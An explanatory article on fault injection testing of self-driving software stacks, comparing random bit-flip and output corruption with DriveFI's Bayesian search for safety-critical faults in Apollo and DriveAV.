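# Targeted and random fault injection in self-driving systems

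## What counts as a fault in a self-driving system, and when is it dangerous?

Fault injection tests a computer system by deliberately corrupting part of it and observing how it responds. The technique dates from the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards. Later tools produced similar disturbances in software. In self-driving cars, engineers inject faults into the driving stack, the software and computing hardware that turn sensor data into throttle, brake and steering commands. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. Most experiments run in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody and an engineer can repeat the same drive with and without the fault.

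Engineers can choose faults at random (random injection) or use a model or feedback from earlier trials to choose the faults most likely to cause a safety violation (targeted injection). Targeted methods exist because driving stacks absorb most random faults before they change the car's motion. Comparing the two approaches requires defining some terms and measuring how close a car is to danger.

### From a pedestrian to a brake command

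Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 60 metres ahead. The camera records a patch of pixels, and the LiDAR, which times the return of laser pulses, records a small cluster of points. Software in the sensor layer filters noise from both, and the perception layer then searches the data for objects. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a current open-source stack in which the default LiDAR network covers a square reaching 76.8 metres from the car in each direction, and users can add a camera detector for pedestrians and cyclists. Each detector produces its own estimate of the pedestrian's position, shape and class.

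Sensor fusion combines these estimates so that the stack does not depend on a single reading. *AV-FUZZER* describes how Apollo, an open-source stack from the Chinese company Baidu, does this with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that blends each new measurement with a forecast from earlier ones. A tracker links the detections from one moment to the next, gives the pedestrian an identity number and estimates their velocity. It keeps the track even if one detector briefly misses the pedestrian. The tracker in Autoware accepts up to 12 streams of detections and publishes its results ten times a second.

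The prediction module extends the track into a likely path across the road. The planning module computes a trajectory that avoids that path, here by slowing the car, and the control module converts the trajectory into a brake command. The command travels over the CAN bus, the network that links a vehicle's electronic parts. The documentation of Apollo 3.0 describes the same order of modules. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested Apollo 3.0 and NVIDIA's DriveAV with their injector, DriveFI. In both stacks, a PID controller, a standard feedback rule, smooths the final commands so that the car makes no sudden changes.

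Some stacks have no such chain. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) tested a layered stack alongside PilotNet, a neural network that maps front-camera images directly to steering commands and so has no separate track or predicted path to corrupt. Layered designs are also changing. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes several generators that produce candidate trajectories and a selector that checks them and picks one, but the selector does not yet run in release 2.0.0.

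### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

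When a self-driving car is 60 metres from a pedestrian, a stray particle may flip one bit in a processor register. This bit flip is the fault. If it changes the lowest exponent bit of the stored distance, 60 becomes 120, and this wrong value is the error. If the car then fails to brake, the system has failed. Often a fault does not lead to a failure. The fault stays dormant if no instruction reads the register's value, and a new measurement may overwrite the wrong distance before the planner uses it. An error is masked if it disappears before it affects the car's behaviour.

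Whether something counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues point out that one component's failure is a fault for the next. If a perception module wrongly reports a distance of 120 metres, the module has failed, and the planner receives an external fault. An experimenter who overwrites a module's output can therefore still call this injecting a fault. Jha and colleagues use "fault" for both the injected disturbance and the resulting error.

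Faults differ in how long they last. A transient fault is a passing disturbance. *ITHICA* (2026) traces such faults to energetic particles, including neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from a chip's own packaging. An intermittent fault comes and goes. *CHAOS* (2026), which presents a fault injector for simulated processors, gives the example of a loose solder joint that corrupts data only at certain temperatures or voltages. A permanent fault persists, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes how, in graphics processors, it can come from a manufacturing defect or from wear and may leave a circuit node stuck at 0 or 1 whatever the input.

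A momentary fault can have a lasting effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped bits in the weights of a driving network, which are stored numbers set during training. The network uses the same weights for every camera frame, so the corruption stays in each calculation that follows. By contrast, a flipped bit in a distance reading usually lasts only until the next reading.

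An error that does not vanish may stop the program or make it hang, which other software can detect. Apollo has a monitor module that does this and a "guardian" module that then selects a safe response. The error may instead cause silent data corruption, a wrong output that no check detects. No backup takes over, and the car keeps driving with, for example, a false distance or too much throttle.

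Error-correcting codes partly protect memory against this by storing extra bits with each word of data. The common SECDED scheme (single error correction, double error detection) corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. Jha and colleagues assume that memory and caches have such protection, so they inject hardware faults into the results of a graphics processor's instructions. Zhao and colleagues flip two bits because SECDED cannot correct both. SECDED can still detect the error, so their experiments apply to a real car only if its software keeps using the corrupted weights after the error is detected. The codes also do not protect against faulty arithmetic. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that processors in large data centres still produce silent errors despite extensive checking.

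### How an injection experiment works

The experiment starts with a golden run, a simulated drive without faults. Jha and colleagues made 50 golden runs of each scenario, where a scenario is a drive from a fixed start to a fixed destination. For each run of one Apollo scenario, they recorded the smallest gap between the car and the nearest obstacle in its path. The median of these gaps was 11.19 metres.

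Next, the engineers choose a fault model, which defines the kinds of corruption the injector may introduce. One of the fault models in the DriveFI study has 41 fault types, each pairing a module output with a false value. For example, the brake command jumps to its minimum or maximum, an obstacle disappears, or a pedestrian is labelled a vehicle. Speeds and positions only double or halve, because the stack might recognise a larger jump as an error.

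The injector then creates a fault plan that specifies what to corrupt, when, and with what value. The simulator replays the scenario, and at the planned scene (one camera frame) code inside the stack replaces the true value with the false one. Engineers then compare the drive with the golden runs. In the DriveFI study, a run counted as a hazard if the car came within 1.0 metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane, defined as straying 0.80 metres from the lane's centre. A hazard by this definition doesn't have to involve a collision, and other studies define hazards differently.

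Simulated drives also vary by chance. Zhao and colleagues ran each combination of fault type and scenario 20 times, and the car left the lane in 1% of their golden runs, which had no injected faults. In that setup, a 1% hazard rate under injection would not be evidence that the faults were dangerous.

A fault model's fault space is the set of all combinations of fault type, location, time and value that it allows. With 41 fault types and 2,400 scenes, a single Apollo drive has 98,400 possible faults, and simulating them all at nine minutes each would take 615 days. The numbers are far larger inside a neural network. Zhao and colleagues cite a count of more than 53 billion possible double-bit flips in one production driver-assistance system, not including the choice of when during the drive to make the flip.

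Researchers inject faults at several levels of the stack:

| Level | What the injector changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Processor registers | Bits in the results of instructions | Yuan and Kurdahi flip register bits while the stack runs on an embedded computer connected to a simulator |
| Network values | Weights stored in memory | Zhao and colleagues flip pairs of bits in a driver-assistance network |
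| Module outputs | Distances, object classes, throttle, brake and steering values | Jha and colleagues remove an obstacle or set the throttle to maximum |
| Sensor data | Images, point clouds, timestamps | Yuan and Kurdahi delay or drop camera frames |

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) released a toolkit of 94 routines that imitate damage and interference in cameras, LiDAR and radar, each at four levels of severity. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead presents a benchmark that corrupts the high-level commands given to the car, for instance by skipping a checkpoint on its route.

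Choosing the level at which to inject faults involves a compromise. Flipping a register bit resembles the physical event, but most flips disappear before they affect a module's output, and each still takes a full simulation to test. Corrupting a module's output always passes a false value to the next module, but this is realistic only if some physical or software fault could have produced exactly that value. Even when injecting into registers, Jha and colleagues write to ones the program is using, and so leave out the faults that circuits would have masked earlier.

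### Stopping distance and safety potential

The same fault can do little harm in one manoeuvre and much more in another, so any measure of danger has to account for the car's situation as well as the fault. In Yuan and Kurdahi's experiments, when 10% of camera frames went missing, the layered stack still completed 94% of drives in which it followed another vehicle, but only 55% of those in which it overtook one.

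Jha and colleagues build theirs from two distances. The stopping distance, d_stop, is how far the car travels before it comes to rest under the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The safety envelope, d_safe, is how far it can travel without hitting anything. The safety potential is the difference:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

The car is in a safe state when δ is above zero both in the direction of travel and sideways.

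On a straight road, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h), and assuming braking of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 33.5² / 12, or about 94 metres. If the road ahead is clear for 114 metres, δ is 114 − 94 = 20 metres.

Jha and colleagues describe a case at this speed in which δ falls from 20 metres to 2 when another car changes lanes in front. At that moment the injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The ego vehicle accelerates, δ drops below zero, and braking can no longer prevent the crash. At the braking rate assumed above, about 0.36 m/s of extra speed lengthens the stopping distance by 2 metres, while using up the original 20 metres would take about 3.4 m/s. The same throttle fault a few seconds earlier would probably have left the car time to recover.

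Lane boundaries also count as obstacles to the side, so leaving the lane is a violation even if no other vehicle is near. The calculation assumes that the steering angle stays fixed while the car brakes, and the curved path is computed numerically. Small angles matter at speed because a heading error of one degree carries the car about 1.6 metres sideways over a 94-metre stop.

The measure is crude in places. For d_safe, DriveFI uses the present distance to the nearest object, which treats a car ahead as stationary and so understates the margin in flowing traffic. The stopping formula also omits reaction time. At 33.5 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second adds more than 3 metres to the stopping distance.

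A critical fault is one that takes the car from a safe state to an unsafe one: δ is above zero without the fault and at or below zero with it. In symbols, the set of critical faults is

F_crit = { f : δ > 0 and δ̂_do(f) ≤ 0 }

where do(f) means that the injector forces fault f on the stack, and the hat marks an estimate, which in DriveFI comes from a statistical model. The first half of the condition excludes situations that were already unsafe, where the fault would get the blame for a crash that was coming anyway. The second half is a prediction, and only a simulation can confirm it. Even a correct prediction does not guarantee a collision, since the car may brake harder than comfort allows or the pedestrian may step back.

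### Difficult traffic and deliberate attack

A self-driving car can also hit someone when every part of it works as built. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to US National Transportation Safety Board findings reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the car's radar first registered her about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system changed its classification of her several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's lane. The investigators said "there were no faults or diagnostic messages" (Fox News, *Dashcam catches the moment self-driving Uber hits pedestrian*).

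Possenti and colleagues explain that the safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation. The distinction is not always clear. Possenti and colleagues count rain and fog as sensor faults in a loose sense, and Avižienis and colleagues would class a design that does not account for jaywalkers as a development fault. Fault injectors mostly leave such flaws in place and add a disturbance.

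Scenario search looks for flaws in the stack itself by changing the traffic and leaving the stack intact. Li and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new test cases from the most promising old ones, to vary the speeds and lane changes of surrounding vehicles until δ became small. They found 13 scenarios in which Apollo crashed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, also controlled only the other vehicles and produced up to 12 distinct types of collision in a single run. Fault search can use the same δ and the same algorithms, but it varies the corruption inside the stack.

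A deliberate attack differs from an accidental fault in its cause. Avižienis and colleagues classify an attack as a malicious external fault, but the flipped bit may be identical, and Zhao and colleagues allow for both cosmic rays and saboteurs in the same experiment. The two also differ in probability, because an attacker can aim for the worst bit at the worst moment, while an accidental fault hits either only by chance. For accidental faults, the subject here, it matters a great deal how rarely that would happen.

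## Why do most random faults cause no collision?

In the DriveFI study, Jha and colleagues flipped bits at random in NVIDIA's DriveAV stack while it drove three simulated freeway scenarios. They ran each scenario 800 times, injecting one fault per run into the result of a graphics-processor instruction. None of the 2,400 runs produced a hazard. The fault silently changed the throttle, brake or steering commands in 1.9% of runs (about 46). In 7.35% (about 176), the software crashed or hung, which a car's backup system should be able to handle.

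In the other 91% of runs, the fault never affected the commands. ASU News' *A soft approach to a hard problem in autonomous vehicles* (2019) reports that about 90% of hardware faults in general cause no problem. The share of harmless faults is probably higher for physical faults in DriveAV's processors, because the injector wrote only to registers that the program was using.

### Errors that vanish inside the software

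Some wrong values do no harm because nothing reads them. ASU News gives the example of corrupted memory that the program never accesses again. The same thing happens between modules. In *BRAUM*, Gan, Whatmough and colleagues (2022) injected 14,196 errors into Autoware over 30 days and traced where the masked ones disappeared. They flipped bits in registers, randomly changed module outputs to simulate software bugs, and imitated attacks. They found, for instance, that while Autoware waits to be engaged, it ignores signals that matter only once the car is moving, so errors in those signals go no further.

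Even when the stack uses a faulty value, a new value soon replaces it. Jha and colleagues note that production stacks repeat their calculations 60 to 100 times a second. At 100 times a second, a false throttle command lasts 10 milliseconds. If it adds 3 m/s² of acceleration, the car gains 0.03 m/s, which lengthens a stop from 120 km/h by about 17 centimetres. Some errors last longer. In the DriveAV runs, where new sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second, the stack sometimes misclassified an object for up to eight frames in a row, or about a second.

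Redundant sensors remove many perception errors. In the version of Autoware that Gan and colleagues tested, one module compared the boxes that the camera and LiDAR software drew around objects. If a camera box differed from the LiDAR box in label, position or size, the module discarded the camera box and kept the LiDAR one. A second module combined the remaining boxes with the raw LiDAR points to map the occupied space, so an obstacle without a correct box could still appear on the map. None of the errors that Gan and colleagues injected into the seven perception modules reached the car's commands.

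However, they counted an output as corrupted only if it lay outside its fault-free range by more than three times the mean value, so some of the "masked" errors may have been smaller disturbances that did get through. Combining boxes with points can restore a missing obstacle, but it cannot by itself remove a false one, so the car may brake unnecessarily.

Jha and colleagues also credit sensor fusion for the resilience of DriveAV's perception. They report that 0.02% of the processor faults led to a misclassified object, and that none of these errors changed the commands. (The percentage must count something other than runs, since 0.02% of 2,400 is less than one.)

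Tracking can compensate for a fault using data from earlier frames, much as fusion does using data from other sensors. If a detector loses a pedestrian for one frame, the tracker estimates the pedestrian's new position from their last estimated velocity. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves only 20 centimetres between frames at 7.5 frames a second, so the estimate is still good enough for planning. Tracking cannot protect an object that has just come into view in the same way, because the object has no history. It also cannot help if the fault deletes the object from the tracker's own output.

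The Kalman filter used in sensor fusion weakens errors that it does not remove. In its simplest form, for a single quantity such as the distance to a pedestrian, each update is

new estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast)

where the gain K, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the new measurement receives. Suppose the forecast is 60 metres, a bit flip turns the measurement into 120 metres, and K is 0.2. The new estimate is 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 72 metres. If all later measurements are correct, each one removes a fifth of the remaining error, which falls from 12 metres to about 4 after five updates and to about 1.3 after ten. The filter has turned a large, brief error into a smaller one that lasts longer. A real tracker also estimates velocity, which the false reading would disturb too.

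The control module also smooths out errors. Its PID controller adds three terms, which depend on the current difference between the desired and actual value, the accumulated past differences, and how fast the difference is changing. One bad input barely changes the accumulated term, but the other two respond at once, so the amount of smoothing depends on how engineers have tuned the controller. Autoware also passed its commands through a low-pass filter, which suppresses sudden changes. In one example from Gan and colleagues, the filter cut an error from 62.1% to 35.4%, but overall it was much less effective than sensor fusion. About 60% of the errors that changed a value by up to 10% still reached the commands, as did all of the largest errors.

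An error that arises late in the chain passes through fewer of these defences. Two of the Autoware modules had no masking of their own, and both were near the end of the chain. Errors injected into them reached the commands 81% and 100% of the time. Yuan and Kurdahi found the same pattern in 2026 when they injected one, three or five bit flips into a layered stack on an embedded computer. Control faults reduced the share of completed drives the most, especially in sharp turns, and perception faults reduced it the least. Overtaking was also sensitive to planning faults, since a lane change depends on a timely decision.

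### Errors that reach the car

A wrong command need not cause a collision, because the stack measures the car's motion again and corrects it. Jha and colleagues show this in a DriveAV run where they corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive frames. The car sped up, and the stack then braked more than in the golden run until frame 232, after which the braking was the same in both runs. The stack made similar corrections after braking and steering faults.

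Such corrections are easy when there is plenty of room. In all six DriveFI scenarios, the ego vehicle began in a safe state, stayed in its lane and had no vehicle behind it. In one of the Apollo scenarios, all the other vehicles were in another lane and followed a different path. Even the study's Bayesian search, which was designed to find dangerous faults, found none in that scenario.

With less room, the same fault can be much more dangerous. Consider again the car that travels at 33.5 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². If a throttle fault adds 3 m/s² of unwanted acceleration, it has to last this long to use up the safety potential:

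| Safety potential before the fault | Extra speed that uses it up | Time at 3 m/s² | Frames at 30 per second | Frames at 7.5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.36 m/s | 0.12 s | about 4 | about 1 |
| 20 m | 3.4 m/s | 1.1 s | about 34 | about 9 |

A single bad frame can be enough to cause a collision at the slower rate when the margin is 2 metres, but a 20-metre margin gives the stack about a second to replace the false command with a correct one.

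This calculation is only an illustration, because it ignores the closing gap and actuator delay. If the obstacle ahead is stationary, the car covers 1.1 metres per frame at 30 frames a second, so a 2-metre margin disappears within two frames even without a fault. Actuator delay makes a collision less likely, since a brief throttle command may end before the engine responds. The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the DriveFI lane-change example, in which the stack ran at 30 frames a second and one throttle fault turned a 2-metre margin into a crash. To use up 2 metres through extra speed alone, a one-frame fault would have to add almost 11 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car can manage. Either the gap was also closing or the fault's effect lasted longer than a frame.

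Timing strongly affected the results in *SUFI*, where Maleki and Sangchoolie (2021) injected faults into a traffic simulator's simple car-following and lane-changing models. They took a parameter that controls how small a gap the car will accept when it changes lanes, and replaced it with 100 false values at each of 20 moments, half a second apart. Of these 2,000 faults, 1,296 were severe, meaning that a vehicle crashed or had to brake harder than 5 m/s². The vehicle that had to brake was the one behind, in the next lane. No fault from the first seven moments was severe, but nearly every fault from the other 13 was. The false value made little difference.

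Of 1,280 single bit flips in the same parameter, 1,220 had no effect. Of the parameter's 64 bits, 61 had no effect at any moment, one crashed the simulator, and the remaining two had severe effects at 13 of the 20 moments. The parameter's normal value is 1.0, and flipping most of the bits in a stored 1.0 changes it by only a tiny fraction. To have a severe effect, a random bit flip therefore had to hit one of a few bits at a bad time.

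The duration of the fault hardly mattered for this parameter. Faults that lasted one simulation step caused 1,297 severe cases, against 1,296 for faults that lasted until the end of the run. This is probably because a lane change is a single decision, and restoring the correct value does not undo it. When Maleki and Sangchoolie slowed the car's reactions instead, 146 of 1,000 lasting faults were severe, but none of the brief ones were.

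### Faults in module outputs

Few flipped processor bits cause a module to produce a false output, so bit flips reveal little about what happens after one. Jha and colleagues therefore also overwrote module outputs directly, in both DriveAV and Apollo 3.0. In one campaign they chose the outputs, the false values and the moment at random, and corrupted a single frame. In others they used their 41 fixed fault types, again corrupting one frame at a random point in the drive. None of these single-frame campaigns caused a hazard. However, they describe only 20 to 50 runs for each fault, a small sample given that an Apollo scenario has 2,400 scenes in which the fault could be placed.

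They then held the faults for between 10 and 100 consecutive frames. With randomly chosen outputs and values, the cars drove visibly worse:

| Stack | Measure | Worst golden run | Worst run with random faults held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Closest approach to an obstacle ahead | 8.7 m | 8.0 m |
| Apollo | Largest distance from lane centre | 0.34 m | 0.7 m |
| DriveAV | Closest approach to an obstacle ahead | 15.2 m | 12.6 m |
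| DriveAV | Largest distance from lane centre | 0.024 m | 0.43 m |

All these values are within the study's hazard limits, although Apollo came close to the lane limit of 0.80 metres. One passage of the paper reports no hazards from this campaign, which held random faults over many frames, but another mentions a few.

Holding one false value constant did cause hazards. In one run, 30 frames of maximum throttle began at frame 400, when the car no longer had enough time to stop. In Apollo, 20 frames of false throttle made the car unsafe. If frames arrived at the same rate as the sensor data, 7.5 a second, these faults lasted 4 seconds and 2.7 seconds. Duration alone did not determine the outcome, because the DriveAV car that recovered by braking also received 30 frames of false throttle.

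Jha and colleagues ranked the modules by how often a fault pushed the car outside the range of the golden runs, either closer to an obstacle or farther from the lane centre. For Apollo, steering angle faults did this in 46% of runs, lane classification faults in 43%, obstacle classification faults in 10% and throttle faults in 7%. This ranking measures unusual driving more than danger, since throttle faults came last of the four but caused the unsafe runs described above. Steering and lane faults probably score highly because a fault-free car stays so close to its usual line that even a small deviation counts.

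DriveAV was vulnerable to the same faults except those that removed lanes or obstacles. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to its free-space detector, a separate neural network that finds the road surface on which the car can drive. Apollo 3.0 had no such detector. If the object detector loses a parked car, the free-space detector can still mark the space as not free without identifying what is there. This provides a second check on perception without duplicating all of it. DriveAV was tested on freeways and Apollo in towns, which may also explain some of the difference.

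### Other stacks and simpler agents

These results come from two large stacks with several sensors and many internal checks. A driving agent with one camera and one neural network might fail more often because it has fewer places where an error can disappear. The evidence is mixed, and the experiments differ in ways that make them hard to compare.

*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) describes a related injector for NVIDIA's driving stack. The injector picks fault locations in the graphics processor uniformly at random and can also corrupt module outputs. It classifies each run by how far the error spread, from masked errors through silent corruption, wrong commands and breaches of the safety envelope to accidents. Kayotee's stopping distance includes the distance the car covers while it perceives a hazard and starts to brake, which DriveFI leaves out. The paper gives no numerical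 results because NVIDIA's data were proprietary, so it offers no test of DriveFI's findings. It criticises earlier studies for testing "overly simplistic" open-source agents with few sensors.

One of those studies, *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018), tested an agent that had learned to drive by imitation and relied on a single forward-facing camera. The researchers disturbed its images, corrupted its hardware and network, and delayed its commands in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. With faulty camera input, the agent completed fewer of its drives and its results varied more. Traffic violations per kilometre rose markedly when commands arrived late. The longest delay they discuss is 30 frames, or two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres.

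AVFI is weak evidence that simple agents are fragile. Its results were preliminary, and the violations included collisions, leaving the lane and driving on the kerb. The faults were much harsher than a single bit flip. For example, a two-second delay might cause violations in any stack, because correct commands would arrive too late to be useful.

Jha, Cui and colleagues provide a closer comparison with DriveFI in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*. Their agent used three cameras, a neural network that predicted the car's path, and a PID controller that followed it. They tested it in three dangerous situations: a car ahead brakes hard, another vehicle cuts in, or two vehicles collide in front.

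The study included 1,500 runs, each with one random transient fault in the graphics processor. Two ended in accidents, and in four others the car strayed more than 2 metres from its normal trajectory. DriveFI had no accidents in 2,400 runs, but this difference does not show that the agent in this study is more fragile. If both systems had the same accident rate, two accidents would both fall in the smaller set of runs about 15% of the time. The traffic was also more dangerous than in DriveFI. On the other hand, the study was testing an error detector that used two copies of the agent on alternate frames. A transient fault affected only one copy, so a single agent might have done worse.

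Permanent faults were more harmful than transient ones. Jha and colleagues simulated them by corrupting every use of one type of processor instruction, so new calculations could not remove the error. Of 1,539 runs, 17 ended in accidents and 14 more in large deviations. Fourteen of the accidents happened when another vehicle cut in, and three when the car ahead braked. Faults in the main processor caused no accidents, but they crashed or hung the software in 41% of the runs with an active transient fault and 73% of those with a permanent one. In this agent, the main processor mostly loads and manages the program, while the graphics processor does the driving calculations.

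Zhao and colleagues more recently injected random faults into openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, as a baseline for their own search. They reversed the signs of two randomly chosen weights in its neural network at a random moment when the car was moving fast and approaching the vehicle ahead. The changed weights stayed in place, but only 0.5% of runs violated the safe following distance. Lane departures remained at the fault-free rate of 1%, and there were no collisions. Changing two weights among millions usually has little effect on the result. But this baseline is milder than random bit flips, because reversing a sign leaves the size of the weight unchanged, while flipping an exponent bit can make it enormous.

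None of these studies injected the same random processor faults into a layered stack and an end-to-end network in the same traffic. Yuan and Kurdahi compared the two designs, but only with missing camera frames. With 10% of frames missing, the end-to-end network, PilotNet, completed 85% of sharp turns and the layered stack completed 89%.

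## How does Bayesian fault injection find dangerous faults, and what did it find?

None of the single-frame faults that Jha and colleagues injected at random caused a hazard, so DriveFI also has a second way of choosing faults, which they call Bayesian fault injection. For every scene of a fault-free drive and each of the 41 fault types, a statistical model predicts how the fault would change the car's speed and direction a fraction of a second later. Equations of motion then give the distance the car would need to stop. If the fault would lower the safety potential δ from above zero to zero or below, DriveFI lists it for testing in the simulator.

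This division between statistics and physics lets the method learn from harmless faults. The random single-frame runs contained no hazards, so a model could not learn from them what leads to a hazard. It could learn how a false throttle value changes the car's speed, and the equations of motion then determine whether that change would be dangerous in a given scene.

### Observing a value and forcing it

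A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join variables without forming loops. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. In a self-driving system, arrows might run from obstacle distance to the planner's throttle request, from that request to the final throttle command, and from that command to the car's speed a moment later.

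Forcing a variable to take a value has different consequences from observing that value. Suppose the road ahead is blocked in 10% of scenes, and the stack applies heavy throttle in half of the scenes with a clear road but in only 1% of those with a blocked one. Observing heavy throttle then lowers the chance that the road is blocked from 10% to about 0.2%. If a fault forces the throttle up, however, the throttle is not evidence about the road, and the chance stays at 10%. A model that treated the injected value as an observation would understate the chance of a blocked road about 45-fold.

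The do-operator, from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, represents the forced case. The expression do(throttle = 0.6) sets the throttle to 0.6 and deletes only the arrows that lead into it. The false throttle value still affects the car's speed, but it no longer counts as evidence about the planner or the road.

DriveFI starts from a golden run, so it also has a record of the road. This lets it make predictions about a particular moment rather than an average over all scenes. For example, given everything recorded in scene 400, it can predict how fast the car would have been travelling in the next scene if the throttle had been 0.6. Jha and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning.

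### A network over three time steps

The network includes the car's measured motion, the stack's record of lanes and surrounding objects, the planner's raw commands, and the throttle, brake and steering commands after the PID controller has smoothed them. DriveFI repeats these variables for three time steps, k−1, k and k+1, and adds arrows from each step to the next. Each step lasts 0.133 seconds, to match the sensor rate of 7.5 Hz.

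Jha and colleagues derived the Bayesian network's arrows from the stack's architecture. If one module's output feeds another, an arrow joins the corresponding variables. For instance, the arrow from the planner's throttle request to the final throttle command represents the PID controller.

Each variable x follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of its parents' values:

x ~ Normal(μ₁p₁ + μ₂p₂ + … + μₙpₙ, σ)

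Here p₁ to pₙ are the parents' values, μ₁ to μₙ are their weights, and σ is the spread. For the car's next speed, the parents might include its present speed, throttle and brake. Jha and colleagues chose this form because it simplifies training and stays numerically stable when probabilities are very small, as they are for rare events. The probability of a full set of values over the three steps is the product of the individual probabilities:

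Pr(X_k−1, X_k, X_k+1) = ∏ Pr(x | parents of x)

where X_k stands for all the variables at step k.

Training estimates the weights and spreads from the golden runs and the runs with random faults. Throttle, brake and steering take all their possible values in normal driving, but some other variables vary only when a fault changes them, so training could not have estimated their effects from golden runs alone.

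Random faults also help distinguish cause from correlation. In normal driving, the throttle and the state of the road change together, so it is hard to tell which one causes what the car does next. A randomly timed throttle fault changes the throttle independently of the road, much as random assignment in a medical trial makes treatment independent of a patient's condition.

The training method is expectation-maximization. It uses the current weights to estimate any missing values, then finds the weights that make the completed data most probable, and repeats until the weights settle. If the logs contained every variable at every time step, training would amount to ordinary linear regression.

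To predict the effect of a fault f, DriveFI sets the corrupted variable to its false value and takes the variables that the fault could not have affected from the golden run. It then finds the most probable speed at the next step:

v̂_k+1 = argmax_v Pr(v_k+1 = v | do(f), O_k)

where O_k stands for the golden values. The same procedure gives the car's next heading and steering angle. DriveFI approximates the distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw many random samples from it. An exact calculation would also be possible, because in a network made only of normal distributions and weighted sums, the most probable value is simply the mean.

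### From a predicted speed to a list of faults

Next, DriveFI calculates where the car would come to rest. It represents the car's motion on a flat surface with three equations:

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = (v tan φ) / L

Here x and y give the car's position, v is its speed, θ its heading, φ its steering angle and L its wheelbase. These equations carry the car forward one step, to its predicted position at k+1. From there, the calculation assumes an emergency stop in which the car brakes at a constant rate and keeps its steering angle:

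dv/dt = −a_max and dφ/dt = 0

In the definition of d_stop, a_max is the highest comfortable braking rate. A nonzero steering angle φ bends the path into an arc of radius L / tan φ but doesn't change its length.

The paper's formula for acceleration along x appears to be wrong. Differentiating the first equation gives −a_max cos θ − v sin θ (dθ/dt), but the printed formula is −a_max sin θ (dθ/dt). On a straight road, where the heading does not change, the printed formula would mean the car never slows down. The mistake is probably only in the text, since a program that used this formula could hardly have predicted hazards as well as DriveFI did.

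DriveFI subtracts the predicted stopping distance from d_safe to get the predicted safety potential. It repeats this calculation for all 41 fault types in each of the 2,400 scenes of a drive. The three Apollo drives in the study required 295,200 predictions, which took less than four hours because DriveFI works from recorded golden runs instead of running the simulator for each fault.

The simulator then replays the drive with one predicted fault in one scene, and the stack can respond to it. Replaying all the predicted faults took about 54 hours. The paper's headline speed-up of 3,690 times is based only on the four hours spent on prediction.

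### The highway example

The paper illustrates the method with the highway case described earlier. A lane change cuts δ from 20 metres to 2, and the injector then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6.

The paper does not give the network's weights, so the numbers below are only illustrative. They use the same braking and false acceleration as before (6 and 3 m/s²) and assume the car would otherwise hold its speed. Over one step of 0.133 seconds, the fault then adds 0.4 m/s.

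| | Before the lane change | After the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| δ without the fault | 20 m | 2 m |
| Predicted speed with the fault | 33.9 m/s | 33.9 m/s |
| Added stopping distance | 2.25 m | 2.25 m |
| Predicted δ with the fault | 17.75 m | −0.25 m |
| Critical fault? | No | Yes |

The fault has the same effect on speed in both scenes, but it is critical only after the lane change. A random injector would have to inject the fault at that moment by chance.

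The result also depends on the step length. With steps of 1/30 of a second, which match the update rate in the paper's example, the predicted δ would still be about 1.4 metres, and the fault would not be critical.

The paper's introduction lists this highway crash among the cases the Bayesian search found. However, the campaign described in the paper consisted of three urban drives, so the crash does not seem to be one of the 460 hazards described below.

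Jha and colleagues compare a second case to a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In their account, the vehicle the Tesla was following changed lanes, and Autopilot then accelerated towards the allowed highway speed. It had not yet recognised another vehicle ahead and did not slow down in time. For the crash, they cite a 2018 article on the news site Teslarati, whose headline describes a research group's demonstration of how Autopilot could hit a stationary vehicle.

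The comparison with the Tesla crash is only about the sequence of events. Jha and colleagues attribute the crash to late recognition of the obstacle, which they consider a design problem, and suggest that a temporary fault that delays recognition could have the same result. They say their injector can recreate such situations. The closest match in the reported results is a group of faults that delete a pedestrian at the moment the stack first registers one. These faults make the suggestion plausible, but they are not evidence that a hardware or software fault played any part in the Tesla crash.

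### What the search found in Apollo

The paper presents DriveFI as a tool for both NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, but it reports Bayesian search results only for Apollo 3.0. The search predicted 561 critical faults in the three urban scenarios. When the simulator replayed them, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, meaning the car came within 1 metre of the obstacle ahead or left its lane.

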